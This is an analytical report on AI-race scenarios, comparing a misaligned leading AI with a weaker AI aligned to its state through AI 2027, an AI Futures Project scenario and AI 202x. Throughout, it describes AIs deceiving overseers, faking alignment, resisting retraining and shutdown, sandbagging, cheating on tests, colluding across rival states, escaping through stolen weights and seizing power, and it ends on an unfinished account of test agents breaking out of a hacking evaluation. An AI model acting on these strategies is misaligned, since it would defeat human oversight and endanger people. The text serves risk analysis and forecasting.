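# A misaligned AI in the lead against a weaker AI aligned to its state: who wins, and which victory is worse for people

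## The question and the terms it needs

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can, and then superintelligence, AI that can do it far better. AI safety researchers fear that such a capable system will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Governments fear that a hostile state will build it first. Most arguments address only one of these fears. This report is about what happens if both come true. In that case, nobody controls the strongest AI, not even the state whose companies built it, while the second strongest obeys a competing government.

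Citizens of the leading country live where the most capable AI is, but have no comparable AI on their side. Citizens of the other country have an AI on their government's side, which may or may not be their own side. People everywhere else have neither. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B., writing from outside the US and China in April 2025, asked whether anyone had justified the assumption that an AGI serving Washington would be better than one serving the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Outsiders also carry part of the risk. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that building AGI probably brings a non-trivial existential risk (a risk of extinction, or of a collapse with no recovery), which for most people is already enough to count as aggression.

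### Where the case comes from

A user of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, posed this case in 2025 as a variation on AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that scenario in April. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described one of its two endings as utopia from the American point of view and the other as annihilation from any human's. In both endings the Chinese AI is misaligned, so it works with the American AI, either against the Chinese regime or against everyone. The LessWrong user changed only the Chinese AI's alignment, supposing that it is weaker than the American AI but, unlike it, aligned to human interests in some form.

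Would the American AI then destroy China along with the United States? Or would it depose the American government and leave Earth and some of the resources in space to the Chinese AI? And what changes if American officials learn that China is about to get more computing power, and that the Chinese AI will be stronger within a year unless they release their own? With that deadline, officials who suspect that their AI is misaligned will lose their lead if they hold it back, and the AI has a reason to act while it is still ahead.

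The LessWrong user's candidates for "in some form" ranged from Chinese communism to an AI guardian of the whole human race, and a victory for the guardian would be very different from a victory for a communist government. The government-controlled version is harder to judge and probably more realistic, since governments that pay for an AI will expect it to serve them.

The stronger AI need not be the misaligned one by coincidence, because a race could produce that outcome. In *AI 202x*, a reworking of AI 2027 that also appeared on LessWrong, one side slows down to check its system and falls behind, which leaves a powerful misaligned AI facing a weak aligned one. A similar trade-off, this time between companies, appears in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the group behind AI 2027. Its fictional American companies OpenBrain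 and NeuroMorph let their models reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people cannot read, and gain a great deal of speed. A third company, Elaris Labs, keeps its model's reasoning in legible text so that it can catch bad behaviour, but this makes the model less efficient. OpenBrain's model ends up both the most capable and the most dangerous. This is fiction, so it shows how the pairing could arise but not that safety work must slow development.

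### The terms

In this report, the *leader* is the most capable AI in the race, and the *rival* is the less capable one. The *leading state* and the *rival state* are the countries where developers built them. When the AI Futures Project scenario opens, the leader belongs to OpenBrain, and DeepCent, the top Chinese company, is more than six months behind.

That gap is the *lead*. Analysts can measure it in months of progress, computing power or ability, and the three measures can differ. For example, Elaris has more computing power than OpenBrain but falls behind it in ability.

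*Compute* is the computing power available to train and run AI systems. With more of it, a developer can train better models and run more copies of them. For example, after the American government moves most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris, over 300,000 automated researchers work around the clock on the next version of Elaris's model.

*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. In the same scenario, Chinese hackers steal the weights of an OpenBrain model called Agent-2, and DeepCent soon runs it under the name Deep-1. A theft like this can shrink a lead in one night, even if the lead took years to build.

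An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend. The term covers anything from bad habits to plans to take power. For example, a model called Neuro-2, which has no plan to take power, is told to update the software of a hospital's medication dispensers. It removes a safety check to make the code faster and tells nobody, though it knows that an overdose is possible, and four patients die.

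An *adversarially misaligned* AI holds long-term goals at odds with its developers' and knowingly works against them. The standard example is OpenBrain's Agent-4, which sets out to make its successors loyal to itself and lets Chinese hackers steal its weights because it wants an ally abroad. Its predecessor Agent-3 is also misaligned, but *AI 202x* stresses that it lacks the introspection to see how far, and it mostly does its job. A misaligned AI is not necessarily bad for people. The AIs at the centre of *AI 202x* deceive their owners, rebel and settle the future as they see fit, and nearly everyone survives and does well, though that outcome is lucky and may not be likely.

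An AI is *aligned to its state* if it reliably does what those who govern the state want, whether or not that is good for anyone else. It would search for a cure for malaria or for every dissident in the country if they ordered it to. One commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another LessWrong post, argued that an AI which truly follows instructions would also follow the instruction to do the right thing. That may be true, but somebody in power has to give that instruction, and they could instead order the AI to turn its creators into god-emperors, which was the commenter's other example.

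A *decisive strategic advantage* is enough superiority to defeat all opponents together and take control of the world. An AI that could disable every foreign arsenal and data centre in an afternoon would have one. An AI can be dangerous without having one. At the height of the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner have missiles, drones and bioweapons within reach, but they put their chance of success at only 10%.

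They are weighing up a *takeover*, in which an AI or a small group of people gains lasting control against the will of everyone else. The definition includes small groups because the summary of AI 2027 describes even its happier ending as a takeover by a committee of company leaders and officials, whose AI gives them excellent advice on furthering their own goals. The committee then happens to use its power fairly well.

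*Lock-in* is a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, that has become practically irreversible. Dictatorships have so far needed soldiers and police, who can desert or refuse to shoot. A regime whose soldiers and police are machines would not have that weakness, and with an AI to advise each new ruler, the regime might last longer than any dynasty has.

The last two terms come from the theory of war. A *bargaining range* is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose the two AIs are contesting 100 units of resources, the leader has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The leader can then expect 60 units from fighting (70 minus 10), and the rival 20 (30 minus 10). Any split that gives the leader between 60 and 80 units is therefore better for both than war.

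A *commitment problem* can still wreck such a deal. It arises when one side will later be strong enough to break the agreement and cannot bind itself to keep it. If the leader will be ten times stronger next year, the rival has little reason to trust the leader's promise to leave it 30 units. The AIs in the AI Futures Project scenario try to solve this by jointly designing a new AI to enforce their agreement. They then need almost a year to manufacture the chips it must run on, and the deal could collapse during that time.

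### Who wins, and which victory is worse

Talk of an AI race usually treats these two questions as one. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Washington's strategy as resting on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, as saying that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Both assume that whoever builds the AI will own it. If that assumption is wrong, the AI itself could win. The officials in the AI Futures Project scenario recognise this when they consider racing on with Agent-4, which would lead to victory for the AI rather than for the United States or China.

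The AIs' relative strength determines how likely each is to win, but which victory would be worse depends on what each would do with the world. Suppose the misaligned AI is two years ahead and would kill everyone for the land and energy they use, while its rival serves a harsh government that at least keeps people alive. The misaligned AI will almost certainly win, and its victory would be worse. If it wanted only distant galaxies and left Earth alone, while the rival served rulers who meant to exterminate a minority and rule forever, the misaligned AI would still almost certainly win, but the rival's victory would be worse. In the first case, shrinking the lead to a week and giving the rival most of the world's chips would change the likely winner but not which victory is worse.

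A little notation makes the separation exact. Let *p* be the probability that the leader prevails, *V*<sub>L</sub> the value for humanity of a world the leader has won, and *V*<sub>R</sub> the value of a world the rival has won. If one of them must win outright, the expected value is

*p* × *V*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *V*<sub>R</sub>.

The contest determines *p*, and the moral comparison is about whether *V*<sub>L</sub> or *V*<sub>R</sub> is larger. Strengthening the leader improves the outlook only if *V*<sub>L</sub> is larger. The sum leaves out deals and the possibility that a war destroys both AIs, so it is only a rough guide.

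"Win" and "worse" also need defining. Another comment on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* criticised the use of "pivotal act" to mean both gaining permanent control of the world and only preventing any other AI from gaining it. The weaker side may be able to do only the second, but if it keeps the leader from taking over, it has arguably won all that its state needed. "Worse" depends on what people value besides survival. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a CCP-run future might give most beings reasonable welfare. It still counts the loss as potentially astronomical, because a "pretty good" civilisation spread across the universe would fall so far short of an excellent one. A reader who mainly wants her children to live will rank the outcomes differently.

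A reply to Tomás B.'s post separates what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence from whether their laboratories are likely to produce one. This report settles the second question by assuming that the rival state has aligned its AI and the leading state has failed to. If each state could either succeed or fail, there would be four kinds of contest.

| | Rival aligned to its state | Rival misaligned |
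|---|---|---|
| **Leader aligned to its state** | Two governments compete through obedient AIs, as in a nuclear standoff. | The leading state deals from strength with an AI that the rival state cannot control. |
| **Leader misaligned** | *The case in question:* an AI that nobody controls faces a weaker AI and the government it obeys. | Two AIs that nobody controls fight or collude, and people have no strong AI on their side. |

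The comparison with a nuclear standoff comes from *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, which adds that humanity has survived that standoff so far, but with only nine participants. The happier ending of AI 2027 belongs in the top right cell because the American AI is stronger, and the United States gives the misaligned Chinese AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. In the bottom left cell, the misaligned AI is stronger, and no government can speak for it.

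### What the answers depend on

Three things can vary in this case. The size of the lead mainly affects who wins, and the rival state's values mainly affect which victory is worse. The degree of misalignment affects both, because a leading AI like Agent-3 might never start a fight, while one like Agent-4 would start a fight and then decide what happens to the losers.

Most of the sources cast the United States as the leading state and China as its rival, which matches their current positions in frontier models, but the roles could change. Writers in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, point out that AI knowledge leaks, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that deploying AI across the economy matters more than having the best model, and that China may already be years ahead in deployment. The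 AI Futures Project scenario reverses these roles for a few weeks. In November 2027, the misaligned Chinese system is the strongest in the world, and the United States has a weaker AI that is mostly aligned and serves American goals.

If the two countries are swapped, the argument keeps its structure, but the likely values of its variables change. According to *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, because China would be coming from behind, and both countries would then be racing recklessly with little time for alignment work. A misaligned Chinese AI in the lead would therefore have a smaller margin over its rival. The moral comparison would be between an uncontrolled AI built in China and one that obeys whoever holds power in Washington.

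## The scenarios written so far and what each assumes

Three scenarios come close to a misaligned leader facing a weaker rival that is aligned to its state, though none follows that exact contest to its end. In all three, AIs from the United States and China make a deal, build a new AI to enforce it, and hide the terms from at least one government. But the outcomes for people range from extinction to owning the Earth and most of space, mainly because the scenarios differ in a few assumptions about which AIs are aligned and who owns the chips.

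### AI 2027 up to the vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one story with two endings. Before the endings diverge, OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up its research, and the Chinese government merges its best AI researchers into a group led by DeepCent. China has only about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind. Early in 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, but it can't steal the chips, and Kokotajlo and Lifland still give OpenBrain twice DeepCent's compute in their notes to the scenario.

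In September 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. The company's safety researchers soon suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. They deliberately train some misaligned models and find that their methods would neither fix such a model nor reliably expose it. Detectors that look for deceptive thoughts inside Agent-4 keep going off, but they also raise false alarms, so the researchers can't show that Agent-4 is misaligned.

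An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials makes the decision. DeepCent is now two months behind, so America would lose its lead if it paused for long. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Humanity survives only in the second ending, which requires two members to vote differently.

### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain rewrites some of Agent-4's instructions and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but doesn't change its goals. Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies, each working at 60 times human speed, and OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers and some weaker AIs to check on them.

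By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off. It prefers to wait, because it hopes to gain all the resources in space and would lose almost none of them by waiting a few years. It wins over officials with excellent advice, and they give it more and more to run. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President sees no reason to stop while America is winning.

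In early 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, infers Agent-5's plans from what it would do in Agent-5's place. The two want different things, but they agree to support each other against people. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments respond by handing factories and weapons over to their AIs.

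In 2029 the AIs propose peace. Under the deal, both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America and China to flourish but actually serves the goals of Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open how it balances the two sets of goals, because the details didn't seem important to them, but people get nothing either way. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 wants the land people live on, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, sends drones after the survivors, and keeps scans of the victims' brains.

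This ending depends on both AIs being misaligned. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal to Beijing, it would have told Chinese leaders that the American AI was deceiving its own government, and they could have taken that warning to Washington. Officials there probably wouldn't have believed them, judging by the other ending, in which American diplomats give China the same warning.

### The slowdown ending

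After the vote to slow down, the committee cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers ask isolated copies the same questions about past work. The copies can't coordinate their answers and contradict each other, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, so it can make little progress on them. It also speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December, OpenBrain and DeepCent are level.

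OpenBrain recovers by getting more compute. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and make them sell it most of their chips. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is aligned. In February Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's model, and American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent by 40%. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but can't stop to check without falling further behind, so it tries a quick fix, which fails.

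By June the American AI is Safer-4, which is far more capable than any person, and it strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. American diplomats say they can prove it if China lets them examine its weights. Chinese leaders think this is a trick. The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own data centres, and DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it already controls security there.

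A month later DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray its government. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Safer-4 can do almost anything it likes with the Earth. DeepCent-2 will let it replace the Chinese government with a puppet state, in return for a few extra percent of space. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty that serves as cover.

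Neither AI trusts the other, so together they design Consensus-1, an AI that puts enforcing the treaty above any order it may later receive. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with these. If one country cheats after replacing 30% of its chips, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that enforce the treaty, along with all of the other country's machines. The longer it waits to cheat, the worse its odds become. The method depends on the AIs being able to build an AI that reliably does what they designed it to do, which OpenBrain couldn't do with Agent-4.

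Around 2030 the AIs help protesters bring down the CCP without bloodshed, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls. Most people live well. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that the Oversight Committee, now ten to twenty executives and officials, could either return its power to elected bodies or keep it indefinitely.

DeepCent-2, the misaligned AI in the slowdown ending, regards the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle, and Consensus-1 in the race ending eventually sees people in much the same way. People survive the slowdown ending because Safer-4, a powerful AI, wants the Earth on their behalf and DeepCent-2 has little use for it. This is somewhat encouraging for a weaker AI aligned to its state, which may also have people to protect. But Safer-4 negotiates from a position of strength, while the weaker AI would be asking a stronger one for the same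 concession.

The ending also assumes that OpenBrain solves alignment in about three months, right after its best model has deceived it. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this ending harder to write than the race ending, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The full team describes it as muddling through, with a combination of luck, intense technical effort and virtuous people winning power struggles.

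### Agent-4, Elara-3 and Deep-2

Kokotajlo has since admitted that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a fight. In the 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 resists. OpenBrain also has two American competitors only a month behind it, and having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one will succeed at alignment. Elaris Labs succeeds with its model Elara-3, partly because the scenario's main author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He also assumes a more competent American government than AI 2027 does.

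Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers take its weights. DeepCent tells its own model, Deep-1, to learn what it can from the stolen AI. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two decide to cooperate. They combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one workforce inside DeepCent, so that each depends on the other. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

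Meanwhile, a whistleblower at OpenBrain leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already cleaned up its records, and it points out anything suspicious-looking in Elara-3's behaviour. After a week of tests, human experts still find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has hidden others elsewhere in the world.

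In November 2027 Deep-2 takes the lead. Elaris, which now has most of OpenBrain's chips, puts 20% of its compute into alignment and control. Agent-4 has lost access to both countries' main data centres, so it offers its services to dozens of other governments, claiming that Washington shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. The United States promises 15% of its AI compute to countries that let inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4 instead.

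Kokotajlo and Lifland had already suggested this strategy in their notes to AI 2027, where American defence officials worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do with America's enemies. They compare the strategy to that of Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, allied with rival cities and destroyed the capital with mostly native armies. A misaligned AI in the lead could look for allies in the same way. It couldn't easily recruit the rival state, whose own AI could warn it, but most countries would have no such AI.

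Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain influence over weapons in many countries, but much of their 10% chance of taking over depends on getting people to fight each other. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of the crisis and don't fear retaliation as people do. The United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

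With no world war to exploit, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 and propose a deal that gives Deep-2 50% of space and Agent-4 25%. Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies and can do as it sees fit with the Earth. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government. The two AIs get most of space even though they would probably lose an all-out war, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small, safe share to a gamble.

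Consensus-1 then enforces a public arms control treaty and a division of space that the AIs reveal only to the highest levels of the American government. Until enough new chips exist to run Consensus-1, countries must switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden compute below 5% of the total. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. In the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow the CCP and other authoritarian governments, and a US-led world government replaces them. People settle their quarter of space and permanently lose the rest.

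Deep-2 leads for a few weeks, which is the case in question with the countries swapped. It doesn't attack, and Elara-3 catches up. Both results depend on the United States having far more compute than China, so that Deep-2 can't win at once and will fall behind if it waits.

If the aligned AI belonged to the country with fewer chips, the misaligned AI could wait, because waiting would make it stronger. It would need to hurry only if the rival state were about to gain more compute, as in the LessWrong user's version. The leading state could not save itself by giving its chips to a more trustworthy company unless it had one.

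Alongside the scenario, Kokotajlo writes that so much upheaval in a few months, followed by a grand treaty, feels to him "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out. The main author finds it hard to predict whether the deal would hold. If it collapsed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would attempt a takeover and there would be a world war. He chose the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model, so his choice is weak evidence that it would hold.

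He also tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He can't tell whether the problems come from his own lack of imagination or from the nature of such conflicts. He took Consensus-1 from AI 2027, so its appearance in both scenarios is weak evidence that real AIs would build anything like it.

Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project scenario also doubted steps other than the deal. One argued that no government would destroy a weapon as powerful as Agent-4, and that Washington would announce a shutdown and secretly keep the weights. If so, the misaligned AI never loses its place in the leading state. Another thought the scenario neglected the war over chips, since a country might attack chip factories if this helped it in the long run. Such an attack could end the American advantage in compute before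 Elara-3 catches up.

### AI 202x and the side that slows down

In *AI 202x*, the misaligned AIs, called Angels, care about people. They want people to stay capable and independent, so they are glad to teach but object to making anyone redundant or dependent on them. They are misaligned because their owners want to sell services that have those effects.

Angel-3 hides its views and designs a successor, Angel-5, that shares them. Angel-5 gains influence in the United States by making itself useful, much as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. It then devises a deal to offer DeepCent-2, which has misaligned goals of its own. The two sides would receive similar amounts of resources, and DeepCent-2 would not be allowed to help people in ways the Angels disapprove of. Angel-5 expects DeepCent-2 to accept, because otherwise its misalignment would become public.

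The two AIs design Consensus-1 to replace them both. Consensus-1 promises to send resources from Mars to Earth, and uses that agreement to build a colony that people cannot destroy. Then the Angels rebel. They use OpenBrain's data centres for their own purposes, which include teaching people and protecting them from each other and from natural disasters. They leave behind no designs for the robot economy that people had hoped to own.

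A side branch pairs a powerful misaligned AI with a weak aligned one. The author considers a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in March 2026, which would have cut off most of the supply of advanced chips. Under one set of assumptions, America's lead is almost nothing if China already makes all its own chips, about four months if half of China's chips come from elsewhere, and about eight months if 80% do. A country that is a few weeks ahead and stops for several months to check its AI will fall behind unless the other country stops too.

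March 2026 passed without an invasion, so the numbers no longer apply, but the argument holds for anything that makes a lead small. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its two-month lead in the same way. It recovers because it has five times DeepCent's compute, an advantage the United States may not have on the side branch of *AI 202x*.

*AI 202x* briefly forecasts that in this branch the misaligned AI could move to another planet, start colonising space from there and destroy humanity. That may be right, but the forecast leaves out the weaker AI, so it doesn't explain why that AI and its state would fail to stop any of this.

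*AI 202x* supposes that three groups of AIs have different plans for how people should live, and that people are equally likely to choose each plan. One group, the Angels, values its own plan at 100 and the other two at 0, so letting people choose is worth only 33 to it on average (100 divided by 3). The Angels value the result at 66 if the AIs instead divide the world, so that each plan applies somewhere and a fourth, misaligned AI also gets a share. They will therefore prefer to divide the world without asking anyone.

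An AI with strong views about people may be harder to bargain with than one that has none. In the scenarios with Safer-4 and Elara-3, the deals are easy to reach because the misaligned AIs care little about the Earth, which is what the aligned AIs want most. A misaligned AI in the lead with its own plan for humanity would want the Earth too. If its rival served a government with a different plan, the two AIs would have to split the planet or fight over it.

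### Tabletop exercises and how much a story can prove

A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play the governments, companies and AIs and respond to each other's moves, so no single writer controls the plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran some while researching AI 2027 and found that the games forced them to be much more concrete about strategy than people usually are. Kokotajlo takes the Elara-3 scenario's pattern of sudden upheaval and a grand treaty seriously because similar things happen "quite often" in the exercises his group runs.

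In that remark, he doesn't say how many games were played, who the players were, or how many games ended each way. "Quite often" could mean three games in ten or seven in ten. Some players may also propose a treaty because they remember the one in AI 2027. For this case, it would be more informative to run the same game many times, changing only which country has the aligned AI, and count who wins.

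The written scenarios can't be used to estimate probabilities either. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe AI 2027 as something like the team's mode, the most likely course of events, and their median date for AGI is somewhat later than the scenario's. Even the most likely course of events can be improbable. If a scenario has ten turning points, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. The later steps are also harder to guess, because they depend on the strategies of AIs more capable than the writers. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

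Writing out every step exposes possibilities that a general argument can miss. Kokotajlo says that until he saw the Elara-3 scenario, he hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned AIs would do if China stole one and gave it to the other to study. He and his co-authors stress that AI 2027 is a forecast, not a recommendation. Their policy proposal is a separate work, AI 2040: Plan A, which Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes as a pathway to delaying superintelligence.

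### The endings side by side

| Scenario | Who leads | Who is aligned | Who holds most compute | Can the AIs make binding deals? | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Agent-5, in the United States | Neither AI | United States | Yes, through Consensus-1 | Consensus-1, on behalf of the misaligned AIs; almost everyone dies |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Safer-4, in the United States | Safer-4 | United States | Yes, through Consensus-1 | The Oversight Committee or elected bodies; DeepCent-2 gets a minority of space |
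| Elara-3 scenario | Agent-4, then Deep-2, then narrowly Elara-3 | Elara-3, in the United States | United States | Yes, though the AIs aren't certain that Consensus-1 will keep to the terms | A US-led world government on Earth and in a quarter of space; Deep-2 and Agent-4 elsewhere |
| *AI 202x*, main story | Angel-5, in the United States | Neither AI, though the Angels care about people | Depends on what happens to Taiwan | Yes, through Consensus-1 | The Angels, who leave people alive and mostly independent |
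| *AI 202x*, side branch | The misaligned AI of the country that didn't slow down | The weaker AI | Possibly neither country by much | Not specified | Probably the misaligned AI |

In the slowdown ending and the Elara-3 scenario, people keep the Earth with the help of an aligned AI whose country has most of the chips. In the main story of *AI 202x*, they do well because the strongest AI cares about them. People can't count on either advantage in the case this report considers. If the aligned AI's state has fewer chips and the leading AI is indifferent to people, the closest match is the side branch of *AI 202x*, which is the least detailed of the scenarios and has one of the worst endings.

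## How misaligned the leading AI might be

The misaligned AIs in these scenarios differ greatly. The Angels of *AI 202x* care about people, while Consensus-1, in the race ending of *AI 2027*, kills almost everyone. A state that found out its best AI was misaligned would need to know whether it resembled one of these or had a more ordinary fault, such as cheating on its tests. The kind of misalignment affects whether the AI would turn on the state and whether the state could still use it against its rival.

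### Five things that can vary

"Degree of misalignment" sounds like a single scale, but an AI can be badly misaligned in one respect and nearly harmless in another.

A misaligned AI's goals can be close to human ones or far from them. An AI that wants people to be healthy but gives no weight to their freedom is fairly close. An AI that wants to compute as many prime numbers as possible is very far. This distance alone doesn't settle which AI is more dangerous. Unlike the health AI, the prime-number AI has no reason to run people's lives, but it might want their land for data centres.

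Goals also differ in their time horizon. If an AI's only goal is to pass today's test, it has no goal left once the test is over. But an AI that aims to own galaxies in a million years can be helpful for ten years first, because such a short delay matters little to that goal.

Misaligned AIs also differ in whether they work against their overseers. If engineers announce that they will retrain a trading AI that cares more about profit than about the law, it might let them, or it might fake good behaviour until they stop. Faking is more likely if the AI has long-term goals, because retraining would remove a goal that it still needs years to pursue.

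A misaligned AI's wants may be modest or unlimited. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing the whole world, and its makers will switch it off if it fails. If it values the world in proportion to how much of it it owns, the attempt is worth a tenth of the world to it, so it will try unless it expects more than that from staying loyal. If it wants only one data centre to run in and already has it, the attempt offers no gain and a 90% chance of losing everything. But if someone takes the data centre away, it has nothing to lose by trying. An AI with modest wants is easier to make a deal with because satisfying them can keep it peaceful, but it stays peaceful only while they are satisfied. Even while it has its data centre, an AI that wants to be certain of keeping it for a thousand years might decide it needs an army to guard it.

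Finally, an AI can be indifferent to people, care about them a little, or be hostile to them. Suppose it needs a reservoir, and people live in the valley. An indifferent AI floods the valley while they are still there. One that cares a little moves them first if that takes little effort. A hostile AI chooses that valley because people live there.

### From cheating to cruelty

Five cases combine these traits. They are ordered from the AI that its state can still direct to the one that would harm people most. The order is loose, since an AI with good values that refuses orders may do less damage than an obedient one that cheats.

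| Case | How far ahead it looks | Whether it works against its overseers | Attitude to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task cheat | To the end of the task | Only to get a better score | Mostly indifferent |
| Overreacher | To the end of the task | It ignores limits that get in its way | Mostly indifferent, with some scruples |
| Decent refuser | Years or more | Yes, when they try to change it | Caring |
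| Schemer | Years or more | Yes, in secret | Indifferent |
| Malicious AI | Years or more | Yes, in secret | Hostile |

Agent-1, an early model in AI 2027, cheats on its tasks. To get better ratings, it flatters researchers and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed. Kokotajlo and colleagues also give an example from real chatbots. Human raters preferred answers with citations, so the models learned to cite sources and made them up when none existed, sometimes knowing they were fake.

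A task cheat wouldn't try to take over, because it aims only for a good rating. Its state could use it against the rival but would have to check everything it did. If asked for a way through the rival state's air defences, it might find one that works only in the simulator its commanders use to grade it. Checking also gets harder as models improve. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the company NeuroMorph detects less and less cheating, but its safety team then discovers that much of the decline came from the model hiding it better.

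The overreacher does try to finish the job, but it takes actions that nobody authorised. It doesn't want to rule, though a large enough task might require it to. No AI could fully carry out an order to "make sure nobody ever overtakes us" without controlling every other country's chips. For a state in a race, this would be the most tempting AI of the five, because it doesn't give up. The risk is that officials order it to watch the rival's data centres and it also switches them off. The rival state can't tell whether the AI acted on its own or on the president's orders, and it retaliates.

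A decent refuser has broadly good values and won't let anyone change them. For example, it might refuse to help plan a first strike and, if its developers tried to train the refusal out of it, pretend to comply until the training ended. Such an AI might take over if it expected its makers to start a nuclear war, or if it thought they were about to change its values. The state could probably count on a decent refuser for defence, but for an attack it would need the AI's agreement, and the AI might warn the other side. Officials would also struggle to tell that they had a decent refuser, because an AI that hides its views and resists retraining looks much the same whether its values are good or terrible.

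A schemer, such as Agent-4, has alien goals and hides them. It would take over as soon as that looked better than waiting or making a deal. Until then, its state could get useful work from it, because the rival's AI is an obstacle to the schemer too. But the AI Futures Project supposes that Agent-4 can refuse or deliberately do poor work whenever someone uses it against its interests, so a state that relied on it would not know which of the state's weapons worked.

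The state also could not easily repair a scheming AI. In the same scenario, government experts conclude that an adversarially misaligned model could probably protect its goals from any further training. The developers would have to shut down their most capable AI and train a new one with different methods.

An AI that wants people to suffer would have the same reasons to take over as the schemer, but it would be less willing to settle for distant space, because the people are on Earth. Its state could use it while their interests coincided, but at great risk, because the AI would count civilian deaths in the rival state as a benefit and advise accordingly. AI companies have no commercial reason to reward cruelty, so this is probably the least likely of the five. It could still arise if someone trained an AI to make threats and carry them out, or if a training error reversed a reward and the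 AI learned to seek what its makers wanted it to avoid.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about real systems comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model it never meant to release.

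In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

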